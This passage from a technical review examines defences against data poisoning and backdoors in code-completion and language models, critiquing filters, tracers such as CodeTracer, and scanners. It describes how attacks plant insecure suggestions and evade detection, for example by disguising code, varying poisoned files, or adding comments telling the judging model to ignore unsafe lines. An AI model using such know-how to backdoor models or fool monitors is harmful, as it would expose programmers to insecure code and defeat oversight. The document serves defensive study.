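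Retraining the model for every setting is expensive, so the same study also looked for a cheaper measure of success. Recall turned out to be a poor guide, with a rank correlation of only 0.31 with how well the defence worked. The share of the remaining data that is clean, known as the negative predictive value (NPV), did better at 0.76. However, a defender who could calculate either measure would already know which examples were poisoned. The measures are also closely related. If r is recall and q is the share of data removed, then

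NPV = 1 − ε(1 − r)/(1 − q)

When the poisoning rate and removal share are fixed, NPV rises whenever recall does, so both metrics must rank the settings in the same order. At a poisoning rate of 5%, where the removal share was either 10% or 15%, the rankings should still be similar. Yet the paper reports a correlation of 0.57 for NPV and −0.05 for recall without explaining the difference, so NPV's advantage is uncertain.

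A small extra test used the more recent 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Coder with a 1% poisoning rate. Raising k from 10 to 50 reduced the grammar trigger's success rate from 100% to 50% and the adaptive trigger's from 25% to 12.5%, but left the fixed trigger's at 100%. These round fractions suggest that very few triggered test inputs remained after filtering. The test was again on summarisation, although Qwen2.5-Coder can write code, and Le and colleagues caution that their conclusions may not apply to code generation.

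### Models that write code

That caution is reasonable because poisoning in the summarising experiments replaced the whole output with one sentence, whereas most of what a completion model learns from a poisoned file is ordinary code. The attacker in those experiments could also add a trigger to the code that the model would later read, but a completion model works on other people's files, which the attacker usually cannot change.

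In 2020, Schuster and colleagues tested both representation filters on two code completion models, GPT-2 and the smaller Pythia, which Microsoft had deployed in its Visual Studio editor. The attacks made the models suggest either ECB, a weak encryption mode, or SSLv3, an outdated security protocol. Some attacks affected every file in which a programmer had to choose an encryption mode or protocol version. Others targeted the files of a single repository, where characteristic text near the top of a file triggered the suggestion.

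The researchers used files from the attacker's own poisoned set to pick the suspect cluster and to set the threshold for spectral signatures, an advantage that a real defender would lack. The table gives each filter's recall and false positive rate.

| Model | Bad suggestion | Target | Spectral signatures: recall / false positives | Activation clustering: recall / false positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
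| GPT-2 | ECB | All files | 80% / 83% | 86% / 81% |
| GPT-2 | SSLv3 | All files | 43% / 49% | 75% / 45% |
| GPT-2 | ECB | One repository | 83% / 90% | 92% / 41% |
| GPT-2 | SSLv3 | One repository | 57% / 57% | 73% / 43% |
| Pythia | ECB | All files | 39% / 55% | 100% / 88% |
| Pythia | SSLv3 | All files | 98% / 21% | 100% / 34% |
| Pythia | ECB | One repository | 42% / 50% | 100% / 55% |
| Pythia | SSLv3 | One repository | 100% / 18% | 100% / 45% |

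A filter that flags files at random has a recall equal to its false positive rate. Spectral signatures did no better in six of the eight cases, including all four on GPT-2. The untargeted ECB attack on Pythia hardly changed the model's suggestions, which may explain why the filter found so few of the poisoned files there. That explanation does not apply to GPT-2, where the untargeted attacks made the insecure option the top suggestion at least 90% of the time.

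Activation clustering did better than chance in every case, but it flagged at least a third of the clean files. Even the lowest false positive rate in the table, 18%, would mean flagging about 14,000 clean files in the jinja2 case, where 20 files were poisoned.

Rubel and colleagues fine-tuned CodeGen on about 3 gigabytes of Python from GitHub. In most of their poisoning attacks, the complete insecure call never appeared in the poisoned files, so the static analyser Semgrep did not detect it. The trained model still suggested the call when a programmer's file contained a certain line, such as a licence notice. At a 2% poisoning rate, the most successful attacks made about two thirds of the 350-million-parameter model's suggestions insecure.

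They ran spectral signatures on that version of the model. In all but one of the attacks, discarding 2% of the training data removed more than half of the poisoned files, and discarding about 3% removed 80% of them. Precision at that point was between 62% and 82%. Using up to ten singular vectors instead of one did not significantly improve precision, contrary to what Ramakrishnan and Albarghouthi had found.

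These figures depend partly on the high poisoning rate. They imply that the filter flagged about 0.5% to 1.3% of the clean files. At the same rates in the jinja2 case, the filter would flag 16 of the 20 poisoned files along with roughly 400 to 1,000 clean ones.

The exception was an attack in which the attacker chooses the bad suggestion after training, through a comment in the victim's project. Removing 80% of its poisoned files meant discarding 60% of the training data according to the paper's text, or 67% according to its table. The table's 3% precision supports the higher figure. But this attack was not yet practical. With 2% poison, it succeeded at most 23% of the time on the small model. With 10% poison, it worked well only on the larger models and in a very restricted form.

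### A filter for near-duplicates

Rubel and colleagues found a more serious problem in the individual scores. Files they had copied but not poisoned scored about as high as the poisoned copies, and some clean files that contained the trigger scored very low. The filter was apparently reacting to something other than the backdoor.

The way they built the poisoned set may explain this. To reach a poisoning rate of 2%, they took 40 files for each vulnerability and made 210 slightly altered copies of each. A large group of nearly identical files lies close together in representation space, so it can add a lot of variance in one direction whether or not the files are poisoned.

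They tested this by building a poisoned set with almost no near-duplicates. Discarding the 2% of files with the highest scores removed only 1.6% of the poisoned files, slightly less than random removal would have. To remove 80% of the poisoned files, they had to discard 86% of the dataset. Several of the attacks still worked, with 46% to 64% of the suggestions insecure.

This result undermines the best evidence that the spectral signatures defence works on code generation. A developer who wants to remove near-duplicates can compare the files directly, without training a model. An attacker who varies the poisoned files would escape both methods. Rubel and colleagues examined only the last hidden layer and note that another layer might give better results. But a defender who does not know the attack cannot tell which layer to choose.

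The filter's success against fixed triggers in summarisation may have a similar cause. The poisoned functions were different programs, but they all shared the same piece of code and the same summary. Adaptive triggers removed the shared code, and in one of the two studies recall collapsed. Neither study tested poisoned data in which the summaries vary as well.

### Other filters for code

None of these five studies ran SPECTRE on a code model, though a test may exist elsewhere. It would be worth trying because robust whitening corrected the same kind of failure, recall below chance, on CIFAR-10. But SPECTRE needs clean data that are close to Gaussian, and a code corpus contains many groups of similar files that do not meet this condition. With k = 50 and the jinja2 case's poisoning rate, its theoretical guarantee would also require about 40 billion examples, although SPECTRE did well on images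 without meeting the guarantee's sample requirement. Whitening would also do little to expose poisoned files whose representations resemble those of clean files.

*Poison Attack and Defense on Deep Source Code Processing Models* (Li, Li et al., 2022) introduced CodeDetector, which searches the training data for tokens that have an abnormally strong effect on the model's output and flags the examples that contain them. It does not use representations, and it avoids the averaging problem because a suspicious token counts as much in a long file as in a short one. The paper's attacks target defect detection, duplicate code detection and code repair, but only repair requires the model to write code. CodeDetector relies on poisoned examples sharing a recognisable token, so it is poorly suited to triggers that change from file to file and to triggerless poisoning.

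ONION, a related filter designed for ordinary text, ranks the words of an input by how much more natural the input becomes when each is removed, on the assumption that a trigger looks out of place. Yang and colleagues applied it to code summarisation and examined as many of the top-ranked words as the trigger contained. Using a language model trained on code to score naturalness, they found that 42% of those words belonged to the trigger when it was fixed, 21% when it followed a grammar and 13% when it was adaptive. Deleting the top-ranked word from each test input stopped nearly all attacks with a fixed trigger. The defence worked far less often against the adaptive trigger, and deleting up to five words made no significant difference.

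## Forensic tracing applied to code completion models

The clustering tracer by Shan and colleagues worked well on images, but it relies on features of classifiers that completion models lack. CodeTracer, by Gao and colleagues, compares the reported code with the fine-tuning files without using the trained model.

### Why the clustering tracer does not carry over

The clustering tracer makes a model forget a group of examples by training it towards a uniform output on them. With ten image classes, a uniform output is a sensible way to represent having no information about an image. A code model predicts one of roughly 50,000 tokens at every position in a file, and most of what it has learned from any file is ordinary syntax. Training towards a uniform output removes that syntax, which conflicts with the rest of the training objective. If five tokens in a 1,000-token file are poisoned, 99.5%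 of the positions trained towards a uniform output are harmless.

The test for whether a group is innocent has a similar problem. It checks whether the loss on the attack event rises after the model has forgotten the group, but only a few tokens in a completion make it unsafe. Suppose a completion has 30 tokens, five of them unsafe. Forgetting a group of clean web files might raise the loss by 0.1 on each of the 25 ordinary tokens and lower it by 0.2 on each unsafe one. The total loss rises by 1.5, so the tracer would keep the innocent group under suspicion. Measuring the loss on only the unsafe tokens would avoid this, but somebody has to identify them first.

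Poisoned web files are hard to trace mainly because each resembles a clean file in almost all of its content. Gao and colleagues argue in an appendix that the clustering tracer fails on code because the poisoned files do not form a separate cluster. Their test of plain k-means on the model's representations supports this, since it missed 67% to 91% of the poisoned files in the jinja2 case. The rarity of poisoned files is a smaller difficulty. The jinja2 case has 20 among 80,020 files, and the clustering tracer had found a lower proportion of poisoned images, five among 50,000.

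### From a bad completion to a fingerprint

The paper on CodeTracer, a three-stage method, gives the example of a programmer who has started a function called `show_add_user` with a comment about processing the template by a secure method. The backdoored model adds three lines that import jinja2 under the name `alias`, open a template file and render its contents unsafely. A scanner that searches for `jinja2.Template` would not find the call because of the new name.

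In the first stage, a large language model (GPT-4.1 by default) turns the completion into a structured description with seven fields, which Gao and colleagues call a fingerprint.

| Field | Content for this event |
|---|---|
| Type of issue | Unsafe template rendering |
| Canonical form | `Template(untrusted_input).render()` |
| Meaning | The code renders untrusted input without escaping it, so the input may run as code |
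| Equivalent variants | The same call after three different ways of importing jinja2 |
| Disguises | Dynamic imports, renamed modules, input read from a file, joined strings |
| Extracted example | The unsafe lines, a plainer version of them and an explanation |
| Notes | Points of doubt, such as the assumption that nothing has checked the input |

The fingerprint's extracted lines are the query for a search through the fine-tuning data, and its other fields specify what a language model should look for in the files that the search returns.

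### Searching and judging

Reading 80,020 files with a large language model would be slow and expensive, so the second stage makes a shortlist. CodeTracer splits every file into its functions and uses UniXcoder, a smaller model trained on code, to turn each function into a vector. It then compares these vectors with the vector of the extracted lines. Let ĉ be the extracted lines, d a file with functions d₁ to dₘ, and E(·) the vector that UniXcoder computes. The file's score is

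H(ĉ, d) = maxᵢ cos(E(ĉ), E(dᵢ)), where cos(a, b) = a · b / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

A file's score is the maximum similarity among its functions, so one bad function still stands out in a long file. If one function has a similarity of 0.9 and nine others have 0.2, the file scores 0.9, whereas the average would be 0.27. Filters that average over all the tokens of a file lose this kind of signal.

CodeTracer keeps the 500 files with the highest scores. If all 20 poisoned files are among them, the poisoned share rises from 0.025% to 4%. In the third stage, the language model compares each of the 500 files with the fingerprint to check for the same unsafe behaviour. CodeTracer flags every file in which the model detects it.

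CodeTracer needed all three stages. Without the fingerprint, it missed 31% to 51% of the poisoned files in the jinja2 case, depending on the attack. When Gao and colleagues compared the raw text instead of using the code encoder, CodeTracer missed 40% to 95%. When they used k-means to divide the files by similarity score, without a language model to judge them, it missed 40% to 85%.

The choice of language model made little difference to CodeTracer, which missed at most 4% of the poisoned files with any of the five alternatives to GPT-4.1. One of these was Llama-3.1-70B, an open model that a company can run on its own servers instead of sending private code to an outside provider.

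### What CodeTracer found

Gao and colleagues fine-tuned CodeGen on 80,000 clean Python files plus the attacker's. They used eight attacks to plant each of three vulnerabilities:

- **jinja2:** the unsafe template rendering described above.
- **requests:** a web request with certificate checks switched off, which lets someone on the network impersonate the server.
- **socket:** a server that accepts connections on every network interface, which can expose an internal service to outsiders.

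The simplest attack puts the unsafe call directly in the poisoned files. Covert hides it in comments and documentation strings, which static analysers usually ignore. TrojanPuzzle also makes copies of each poisoned file and, in each copy, replaces part of the unsafe call, such as the word "render", with random text. Three versions of CodeBreaker disguise the library's name, for example by encoding it in Base64. TrojanPuzzle used 140 poisoned files, and the other attacks used 20 each. The researchers generated 100 malicious completions and averaged the results of ten runs.

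The table shows selected results. "Success" is the share of test prompts for which the model produced the unsafe code, before and after removing the files that CodeTracer flagged. Precision was calculated from the published counts.

| Vulnerability and attack | Success before / after | Missed by the clustering tracer | Missed by CodeTracer | Clean files flagged by CodeTracer | CodeTracer's precision |
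|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| jinja2, simple | 52% / 2% | 63% | 1% | 40 | 33% |
| jinja2, CodeBreaker (Base64) | 65% / 1% | 17% | 1% | 36 | 35% |
| jinja2, TrojanPuzzle | 17% / 0% | 68% | 3% | 52 | 72% |
| requests, simple | 89% / 3% | 71% | 1% | 26 | 43% |
| requests, CodeBreaker (Base64) | 64% / 0% | 73% | 0% | 72 | 22% |
| socket, TrojanPuzzle | 23% / 0% | 89% | 2% | 28 | 83% |

Across all 24 combinations, CodeTracer missed at most 3% of the poisoned files, and the attacks succeeded at most 3% of the time after removal. The clustering tracer missed between 17% and 89%. A trace with CodeTracer took 47 seconds and cost $0.33 for 500 judgements.

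Much of this advantage comes from having a reported completion to compare files with. Gao and colleagues also tested a language model as an ordinary detector, without that completion, and it missed 62% to 89% of the poisoned files in the jinja2 case. CodeQL, a widely used static analyser, missed 47% to 100% of them.

Two further tests made the evidence harder to recognise. One test spread the unsafe behaviour over several pieces of code, each harmless alone. One function returned a template object, another rendered it, and a third combined the two. CodeTracer missed 2% of the poisoned files in this test. In the other test, the reported completion contained much unrelated code, and CodeTracer missed at most 3%.

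Attackers who knew the method did not do much better. Some padded the malicious function with irrelevant code to lower its similarity score, and CodeTracer missed 5% of their files. Others added comments telling the language model to ignore the unsafe lines, and CodeTracer missed 2%. The paper's explanation for the first result is that unrelated code around a function cannot dilute the function's own vector, but in the attack it describes, the padding was inside the function. This amount of padding was still not enough to evade CodeTracer in most cases, though a longer function might have a different vector.

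### How well the clustering tracer was tested

The results for the clustering tracer are less conclusive than the table suggests. A trace took 86 seconds on two H100 graphics cards. The original algorithm fine-tunes the model on the whole training set for every group it tests, and isolating 20 files among 80,020 takes about 12 rounds of halving. That would leave seven seconds per round to fine-tune on some 80,000 files, which is implausibly fast even for the smallest version of CodeGen. The paper also lists a cost of $0.34 per trace, although the original algorithm never calls a paid language model. (The figure may include rented computing time.)

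Gao and colleagues state that they used the official implementations of all the methods they compared, but the clustering tracer's running time suggests that it started from a shortlist or left out part of the unlearning. They checked that they could reproduce the published results of the other methods, but printed the figures for only two, neither of which was the tracer.

Several of the remaining methods were designed for much smaller searches, such as finding which passage in a prompt led to an answer. One of them, Step-by-Step, asks a language model about one candidate file at a time and also cost $0.33. The model cannot have read 80,000 files for that price, so Step-by-Step must have used a shortlist too. If the shortlist left out most of the poisoned files, the method could not have found them, however well the model judged the files on the list.

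Even as tested, the clustering tracer was much better than guessing. For the Base64 attack on jinja2, it flagged about 234 files, of which 17 were poisoned, a precision of 7% compared with 0.025% for random selection. Its list would have been a reasonable starting point for a manual search.

### A false positive rate that rounds to zero

CodeTracer's false positive rate rounded to 0.00 in every combination because Gao and colleagues divided the number of wrongly flagged files, which ranged from 25 to 72, by 80,000. When the attacker had planted 20 files, precision was between 22% and 44%. Precision was 72% to 83% in the three TrojanPuzzle tests, mainly because they had seven times as many poisoned files.

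Dividing by the number of clean files that the language model judged gives a more informative error rate. CodeTracer can flag only files on its shortlist, which contained about 480 clean files in the simplest jinja2 attack. The model wrongly accepted 40 of them, or about 8%. The search had already excluded the other 79,520 clean files, so they provide no evidence of how well the model judges code.

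This precision is high enough for repairing the model but too low to justify accusing anyone. Removing the flagged clean files may even help if they contain unsafe code.

The test with eight million clean files has the same reporting weakness. The number of poisoned files stayed the same, CodeTracer missed at most 2% of them, and the false positive rate was again 0.00. With that many clean files, a rate that rounds to 0.00 could mean up to 40,000 false alarms. If the shortlist still held 500 files, at most about 480 of them were false alarms, and precision was at least 4%.

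That test is also hard to reconcile with another result. On the 80,000-file corpus, shortening the list from 500 files to 250 raised the share of poisoned files missed from at most 3% to between 5% and 9%. At least one of the 20 poisoned files therefore usually ranked below more than 200 clean ones. In a corpus a hundred times as large, with the same mix of clean code, such a file would rank below more than 20,000 clean ones, far outside a shortlist of 500.

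One possible explanation is that the added files had less to do with web templates than the original ones, which would make the larger search easier than it looks. Alternatively, the shortlist may have grown with the corpus, which would also have raised the cost. A list of 50,000 files would cost about $33 per event at the same price per judgement.

### Resemblance and causation

CodeTracer finds training files with the same flaw as the reported code, but it does not test whether those files caused the bad suggestion. It does not use the model that made the suggestion, so it would return the same files if the completion had come from a different model, or if CodeGen had learned the unsafe call from public code before fine-tuning.

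The two coincide in the experiments because the researchers planted the poisoned files themselves and knew which ones they were, but they may not coincide in a real investigation. Programmers write unsafe template code by mistake, and they often switch off certificate checks while testing and forget to switch them back on. They may also deliberately let a server accept connections on every interface, for instance when it runs inside a container. A file like this, written without malice, may match the fingerprint as closely as a poisoned one.

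Some of the clean files that CodeTracer flagged were probably like this. They count as false positives because the attacker did not plant them, but they could still have made the unsafe completion slightly more likely. The counts alone do not show whether the language model misread a flagged clean file or correctly found the same flaw in it.

In one test, Gao and colleagues planted files from four attacks in the same training set and then traced an event that only one attack had caused. CodeTracer missed at most 2% of the responsible files, with a false positive rate of 0.00 and an accuracy of 1.00. They conclude that it identified the true source, but these figures are too coarse to establish that. With 20 files per attack, the other three attacks contributed 60 files. If CodeTracer had wrongly flagged all 60, the false positive rate would have been 0.07%, and the two figures would still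 have rounded to 0.00 and 1.00.

CodeTracer may well have flagged many of them. All four attacks plant the same unsafe rendering in different disguises, and the fingerprint lists equivalent variants so that it can match disguised poison. Matching these variants also makes it harder to tell one attacker's files from another's.

The drop in attack success after removal is better evidence of causation, but it lacks a control. In the simplest jinja2 attack, the researchers removed about 60 files, 20 poisoned and 40 clean, and success fell from 52% to 2%. To show that the poisoned files were responsible, they could have retrained once without the 20 poisoned files and once without the 40 clean ones. A third run could have removed 60 randomly chosen files with similar template code. They report none of these runs, nor the rate of unsafe completions for a model fine-tuned only on the clean files.

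The other tracers are a partial substitute because they removed different files. Against the version of CodeBreaker that renames the library, the tracer RAGForensics removed 209 clean files and about half of the poisoned ones, but the attack's success rate fell only from 72% to 54%. RAGForensics also begins by retrieving relevant files, so removing related clean code apparently does not stop the attack while half of the poisoned files remain, though the clean files it removed did not necessarily contain the flaw.

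The missing controls matter because success rates can change for reasons other than the removal of poison. In the jinja2 case, an attack called CodePoi succeeded 62% of the time before any files were removed. One of the weakest tracers removed about two of the attack's 20 poisoned files, along with about 18 clean ones, and the success rate fell to 33%. The other ten tracers left rates between 33% and 43%, whether they had found a tenth of the poisoned files or two fifths. The initial 62% may have been unusually high, or retraining alone may change the rate by that much.

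As a final step, an investigator could test causation by retraining the model without the files from one source at a time and checking whether the unsafe completion persists. This is feasible with only about 60 flagged files. Gradient-based influence methods also need much less computation to score 500 files instead of 80,020, but unlike CodeTracer, they need the model's parameters.

Another useful test would be to give CodeTracer an unsafe suggestion from an unpoisoned model. The clustering tracer passed a similar test on classifiers, but CodeTracer cannot test the model to rule out poisoning. If the training data contain honest mistakes that match the reported code, CodeTracer will flag them as backdoored. Gao and colleagues recommend human review to catch fabricated reports, but that would not help here, because a genuine report of an innocent error would pass the review.

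### Finding an event before a user reports one

Two recent methods search for malicious output by querying the model. CodeTracer could trace any output they find, so an investigation could begin before a programmer notices unsafe code.

*Localizing Malicious Outputs from CodeLLM* (Borana, Liang and colleagues, 2025) presents FreqRank, which relies on a backdoored model repeating the malicious text whenever the trigger is present. FreqRank makes ten variants of an input by inserting unrelated snippets, then collects the model's outputs. Ordinary code should change from one output to the next while the malicious text stays, so FreqRank finds the strings that the outputs have in common. It keeps the ten longest and ranks them by how many outputs contain them.

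The researchers fine-tuned two open models, CodeLlama and CodeGemma, on 90,000 examples, 6% of them poisoned. For a third model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, they put the backdoor in the instructions that accompany every request, so there were no poisoned training files to trace. Across three coding tasks, FreqRank ranked the malicious string first in 69% of cases and among the top five in 98%. Sorting by length alone put the string first in 33%.

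These tests started from inputs that already contained the trigger, so they measured how well FreqRank isolates the malicious part of an output, not whether it can discover a backdoor. The malicious string was also always the same, and in the two tasks that produced code it was a division by zero. If an attack changed its file and variable names each time, the malicious outputs would have shorter strings in common. Borana and colleagues add that FreqRank may not detect a backdoor that deletes a line instead of inserting one.

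CodeScan can start without a trigger. Yan, Arora and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Data Poisoning in Code Generation LLMs via Black-Box, Vulnerability-Oriented Scanning*, use the observation that a poisoned model tends to complete the attacker's code once it has been given the first token. The person running the scan names a type of vulnerability and supplies 20 ordinary prompts that should lead to secure code. CodeScan then works through a vocabulary one token at a time:

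1. Append the token to each of the 20 prompts and collect the completions.
2. Convert each line to a syntax tree, replacing variable names, constants and arguments with placeholders, so that code with the same structure looks the same.
3. Group the completions by structure, line by line, and check whether one group dominates. If more than five completions share a structure and it is at least twice as common as the next, the pattern counts as dominant.
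4. Ask a language model, GPT-5 mini, whether the recurring code contains the named vulnerability. If so, report the model as poisoned and return the code.

Clean models also produce recurring structure, so recurrence alone is not suspicious. For example, a clean model may list the months of the year after the token `month` for every prompt. The vulnerability check in the last step is meant to exclude such cases, but it depends on a capable judge. In a separate test on code disguised to evade GPT-4, when told which vulnerability to look for, GPT-4 recognised it 23% of the time and GPT-5 mini 98% of the time.

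Yan and colleagues tested CodeScan on 117 models, most of them with about seven billion parameters. In the main comparison, it detected all the poisoned models, including those with triggerless attacks as well as backdoors, with an average F1 of about 0.98. It also flagged two of the 27 clean models. A scan took just under an hour on average. Most models had poisoning rates of 1% to 5%, and the lowest rate in a separate test, 0.175%, was still seven times the rate in the jinja2 case.

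A scan covers only the vulnerabilities named in advance. CodeScan can also miss part of an attack. When one model had learned three differently written versions of the same flaw, CodeScan found two of them. The version it missed produced the unsafe code for only one or two of the 20 prompts.

CodeTracer could use the code that CodeScan recovers as its search query, though neither paper tests the combination. The recovered code would be weaker evidence than a user's report, because CodeScan supplies the first token of the unsafe code and the model might never have suggested that code to a programmer. The two methods' errors could also compound. If CodeScan wrongly flagged a clean model, CodeTracer would search the training data for code with the same flaw, and every file it returned would come from an honest programmer.

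## When poisoned examples do not stand out

CodeTracer finds poisoned files because they contain the same flaw as the reported code. Every other filter and tracer also relies on some difference between poisoned and clean examples, and each of these differences can disappear.

| Method | Difference it relies on | When the difference disappears |
|---|---|---|
| Spectral signatures, SPECTRE | Extra variance along some direction of the representations | The poisoned examples are few or lie among the clean ones |
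| Activation clustering | A separate group in the representations | The clean examples form clearer groups of their own |
| SEVER, gradient clipping | Outlying gradients | The model already fits the poisoned examples |
| Trimmed loss | High loss | The model learns the poison as quickly as the clean data |
| Clustering tracer | A shared effect on the model's parameters | A few poisoned tokens barely change the gradient of a long file |
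| Influence methods such as GAS | High influence on the attack event | Clean examples push the model in the same direction |
| CodeTracer | Resemblance to the bad output | Honest files contain the same flaw |
| Static analysis | A known unsafe pattern in the code | The attacker disguises the code, or no rule covers it |

Without an attack event to start from, the designer of a filter has to guess this difference in advance.

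### Triggers that are ordinary features

The guarantees of robust statistics depend on an assumption about the clean data, for example that extreme values are no more common than in a Gaussian. In *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) point out that nobody has a comparable description of how photographs are distributed. They argue that without one, a defender cannot tell a trigger from a natural feature of the data.

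An attacker can choose any pattern as the trigger, including one that occurs in honest data. The poisoned dataset then looks like an honest dataset in which that pattern happens to correlate with one class. A detector that has only the data must treat the two datasets alike, so it either misses the poison in one or flags honest examples in the other.

Khaddaj and colleagues pasted computer-generated hats onto some of the cat photographs in ImageNet and left the labels unchanged. The trained model then became more likely to predict "cat" when they added a hat to a picture of something else. Each altered training photograph shows a cat in a hat and is correctly labelled "cat", so it is hard to say what a filter should detect.

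Some triggers work on models that no one has poisoned. Adding a tennis ball to a photograph can make an ordinary ImageNet classifier predict "tennis ball", and antlers make CIFAR-10 classifiers more likely to predict "deer". *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022) reports that most kinds of planted backdoor have natural counterparts in models trained on clean data. For example, a small patch can work on a normally trained image classifier much as the BadNets patch works on a poisoned one.

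None of this rules out detection in practice. Khaddaj and colleagues support their claim with examples, not with a theorem about real datasets, and they concede that the hats would need more careful editing to look natural to a person. But the examples do make a good case that every filter needs an assumption, so it matters how much an attacker loses by violating it. They sort existing defences by the assumption each one makes:

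- **Poisoned and clean examples lie apart in the representations.** Spectral signatures, activation clustering and SPECTRE all assume this. An attacker who knows about the defence can design poison that violates it.
- **The trigger has a certain form, such as a small patch.** A hat does not fit this description.
- **Poisoned examples do not help the model with clean ones.** Clean-label poison can violate this, because its labels are correct.
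- **The features that matter occur in more clean examples than the attacker can alter.** This assumption supports defences in which models trained on separate parts of the data vote on the answer. A few poisoned examples can then change only a few votes.

The voting defence comes with a guarantee, but splitting up the data makes it harder to learn the many useful features that occur in only a few examples. In the jinja2 case, 20 poisoned files could corrupt up to 20 of the voting models, so an answer would be guaranteed to be safe only if it led by more than 40 votes. With 100 models, each would have only about 800 files to learn from.

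### Assuming that the trigger is the strongest feature

Khaddaj and colleagues instead assume that the trigger has a stronger effect on the model than any other feature that appears in the same number of examples. An attacker who weakens this effect to escape detection also weakens the attack.

They define a feature as any yes-or-no property of an input, such as whether a picture contains a red square. Let g(k) be the model's average output on examples with the feature when exactly k training examples have it. (The output here measures how strongly the model favours the example's label.) The strength of the feature is the effect of adding one more example:

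s(k) = g(k + 1) − g(k)

If p training examples contain the trigger, a successful backdoor raises g from a low value at k = 0 to a high value at k = p, so the strength must be high somewhere in between. But the method measures it only at k = αp, where α is the share of the data used to train each of many test models, and the strength may be low there. In the earlier example with identical poisoned examples, the model's response to the trigger was k/(k + 1), so the first copy raises the response by 0.5 and the 51st by only 0.0004.

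The detection method works as follows:

1. Train many models on random subsets of the data. Khaddaj and colleagues trained 100,000 for each experiment, usually on random halves of CIFAR-10.
2. For each training example, fit a linear formula that predicts the output on that example from the list of examples in the subset. The coefficients estimate how much every other example affects it.
3. Search for a group of examples that strongly support one another. Start with a random group of a chosen size and swap members as long as this improves the total, then repeat from 1,000 starting points for each size.
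4. Score each example by how often it ends up in a final group, and remove the 10% with the highest scores.
5. Retrain on the rest.

Step 3 uses a heuristic because finding the best group exactly is NP-hard. The theory's guarantee that the best group is the poisoned one holds only if the trigger is stronger than other features by a margin that is large compared with the error of the linear formulas.

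Khaddaj and colleagues tested eight attacks on CIFAR-10. For five of them, the table gives the model's accuracy on triggered test images, where a low number means the attack succeeded. Inverse self-paced learning is an existing defence that assumes training on poisoned examples does not improve performance on clean ones.

| Attack and poisoning rate | No defence | Activation clustering | SPECTRE | Spectral signatures | Inverse self-paced learning | Strongest feature |
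|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dirty-label, 1.5% | 20% | 20% | 20% | 31% | 86% | 85% |
| Dirty-label, 5% | 13% | 13% | not reported | 14% | 86% | 83% |
| Clean-label, 1.5% | 76% | 83% | 81% | 85% | 86% | 84% |
| Clean-label, 5% | 42% | 51% | 51% | 86% | 86% | 85% |
| Clean-label without distortion, 10% | 52% | 57% | 52% | 72% | 71% | 85% |

Only the new method kept accuracy on triggered images at 83% or more in all eight attacks, but inverse self-paced learning did slightly better in six of them. The new method was clearly ahead only on the last attack in the table, where the images had correct labels and the attacker had not distorted them. It also reduced accuracy on ordinary images by 1.6 to 3.3 percentage points.

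SPECTRE's poor results are surprising, since Hayase and colleagues had found that it removed nearly all the poison in several attacks on the same dataset. Khaddaj and colleagues used the published SPECTRE code with a smaller ResNet, and they do not explain why their results differ.

In the dirty-label attack with 5% poison, the new assumption failed at first. Models trained on half of the data learned the backdoor completely, so more poison made no difference and the trigger's measured strength was close to zero. The estimated strengths ranked a poisoned image above a clean one only 61% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Training on 30% of the data instead raised this to 99%. The researchers diagnosed the problem by examining images they knew to be poisoned, which a real defender could not do.

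The strongest feature may also be one that occurs naturally in clean data. Khaddaj and colleagues accept this, because such a feature would make a better trigger than the one the attacker planted. But in a code corpus, removing the examples with that feature could delete the files that teach a model to use a rare library. Training 100,000 code models is also infeasible. A defender could estimate influence with less computation, but errors in those estimates would weaken the guarantee.

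### A fixed number of documents in a growing dataset

Even a trigger with a strong effect may add little variance if few examples contain it. In an October 2025 paper, Souly and colleagues measured how many poisoned documents an attacker needs. For the main experiment, they trained 72 language models from scratch.

The researchers trained models of four sizes, up to 13 billion parameters, on about 20 tokens per parameter. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and on double that amount. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the data and repeated each combination three times. Each poisoned document contained the opening of an ordinary text, then a trigger, then several hundred random tokens, to teach the model to write gibberish after the trigger. They counted an attack as successful if the trigger increased perplexity, a measure of how unpredictable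 text is, by more than 50.

The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but succeeded at every model size with 250, raising perplexity by more than 200. These 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest, when each model was trained on the standard amount of data.

In their fine-tuning experiments, Souly and colleagues taught Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to comply with harmful requests that contained a trigger. For a dataset of n examples with β poisoned ones, they fitted the formula

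success rate = 0.86 × n^(−0.86^β)

According to this formula, an 80% success rate takes about 30 poisoned examples when n is 1,000 and about 34 when n is 100,000. The researchers caution that other formulas would fit the data equally well. The number also depends on how the developer trains the model. In one test on GPT-3.5 Turbo, an attacker needed about 20 poisoned examples at the highest learning rate and 90 at the lowest.

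The backdoors were simple, and further training could weaken them. In another experiment, the trigger made models switch from English to German. Fine-tuning on at least 100 German questions with English answers reduced the attack's success rate on GPT-3.5 Turbo to below 30%. Similar fine-tuning reduced it almost to zero on Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters (unrelated to Microsoft's code completion model of the same name). Anthropic says it is unclear whether the number of poisoned examples needed stays constant for larger models or for more complex behaviour such as backdooring code, which earlier work had found harder to achieve. Gao and colleagues showed that 20 files can be enough to poison a code model, but they did not show that this number stays constant as the corpus grows.

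If the number does stay constant, methods based on variance have a severe problem. The separation lemma by Tran and colleagues requires the clean and poisoned means to be at least σ√(6/ε) apart, where σ is the largest standard deviation of either group in any direction.

| Data under inspection | Poisoned share | Required distance |
|---|---|---|
| A typical image experiment | 10% | 8σ |
| 20 poisoned files among 1,000 about web templates | 2% | 17σ |
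| 20 among 80,020 (the jinja2 case) | 0.025% | 155σ |
| 20 among eight million | 0.00025% | 1,550σ |
| 250 documents in the data of the 13-billion-parameter model | 0.00016% | 1,900σ |

(The last row treats the share of tokens as if it were the share of documents.)

A distance of 155σ is implausibly large. If a representation has 1,000 coordinates, a typical clean file lies at most about 32 standard deviations (√1,000) from the centre. Poisoned files at 155σ would be about five times as far out, and a simple distance check would find them without any spectral method. In 1,000 dimensions, the lemma is useful only when ε is above about 0.6%.

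The filter may still detect poison that lies closer than the lemma requires. If the clean data were Gaussian with equal variance in every direction, the filter could detect the 20 files in the jinja2 case at about 21σ. With eight million files, the distance needed would rise to 67σ, again farther out than a typical clean file. Real code is much less regular, so the distances would probably have to be greater. Narrowing the search to web templates would help more, since the lemma then requires only 17σ.

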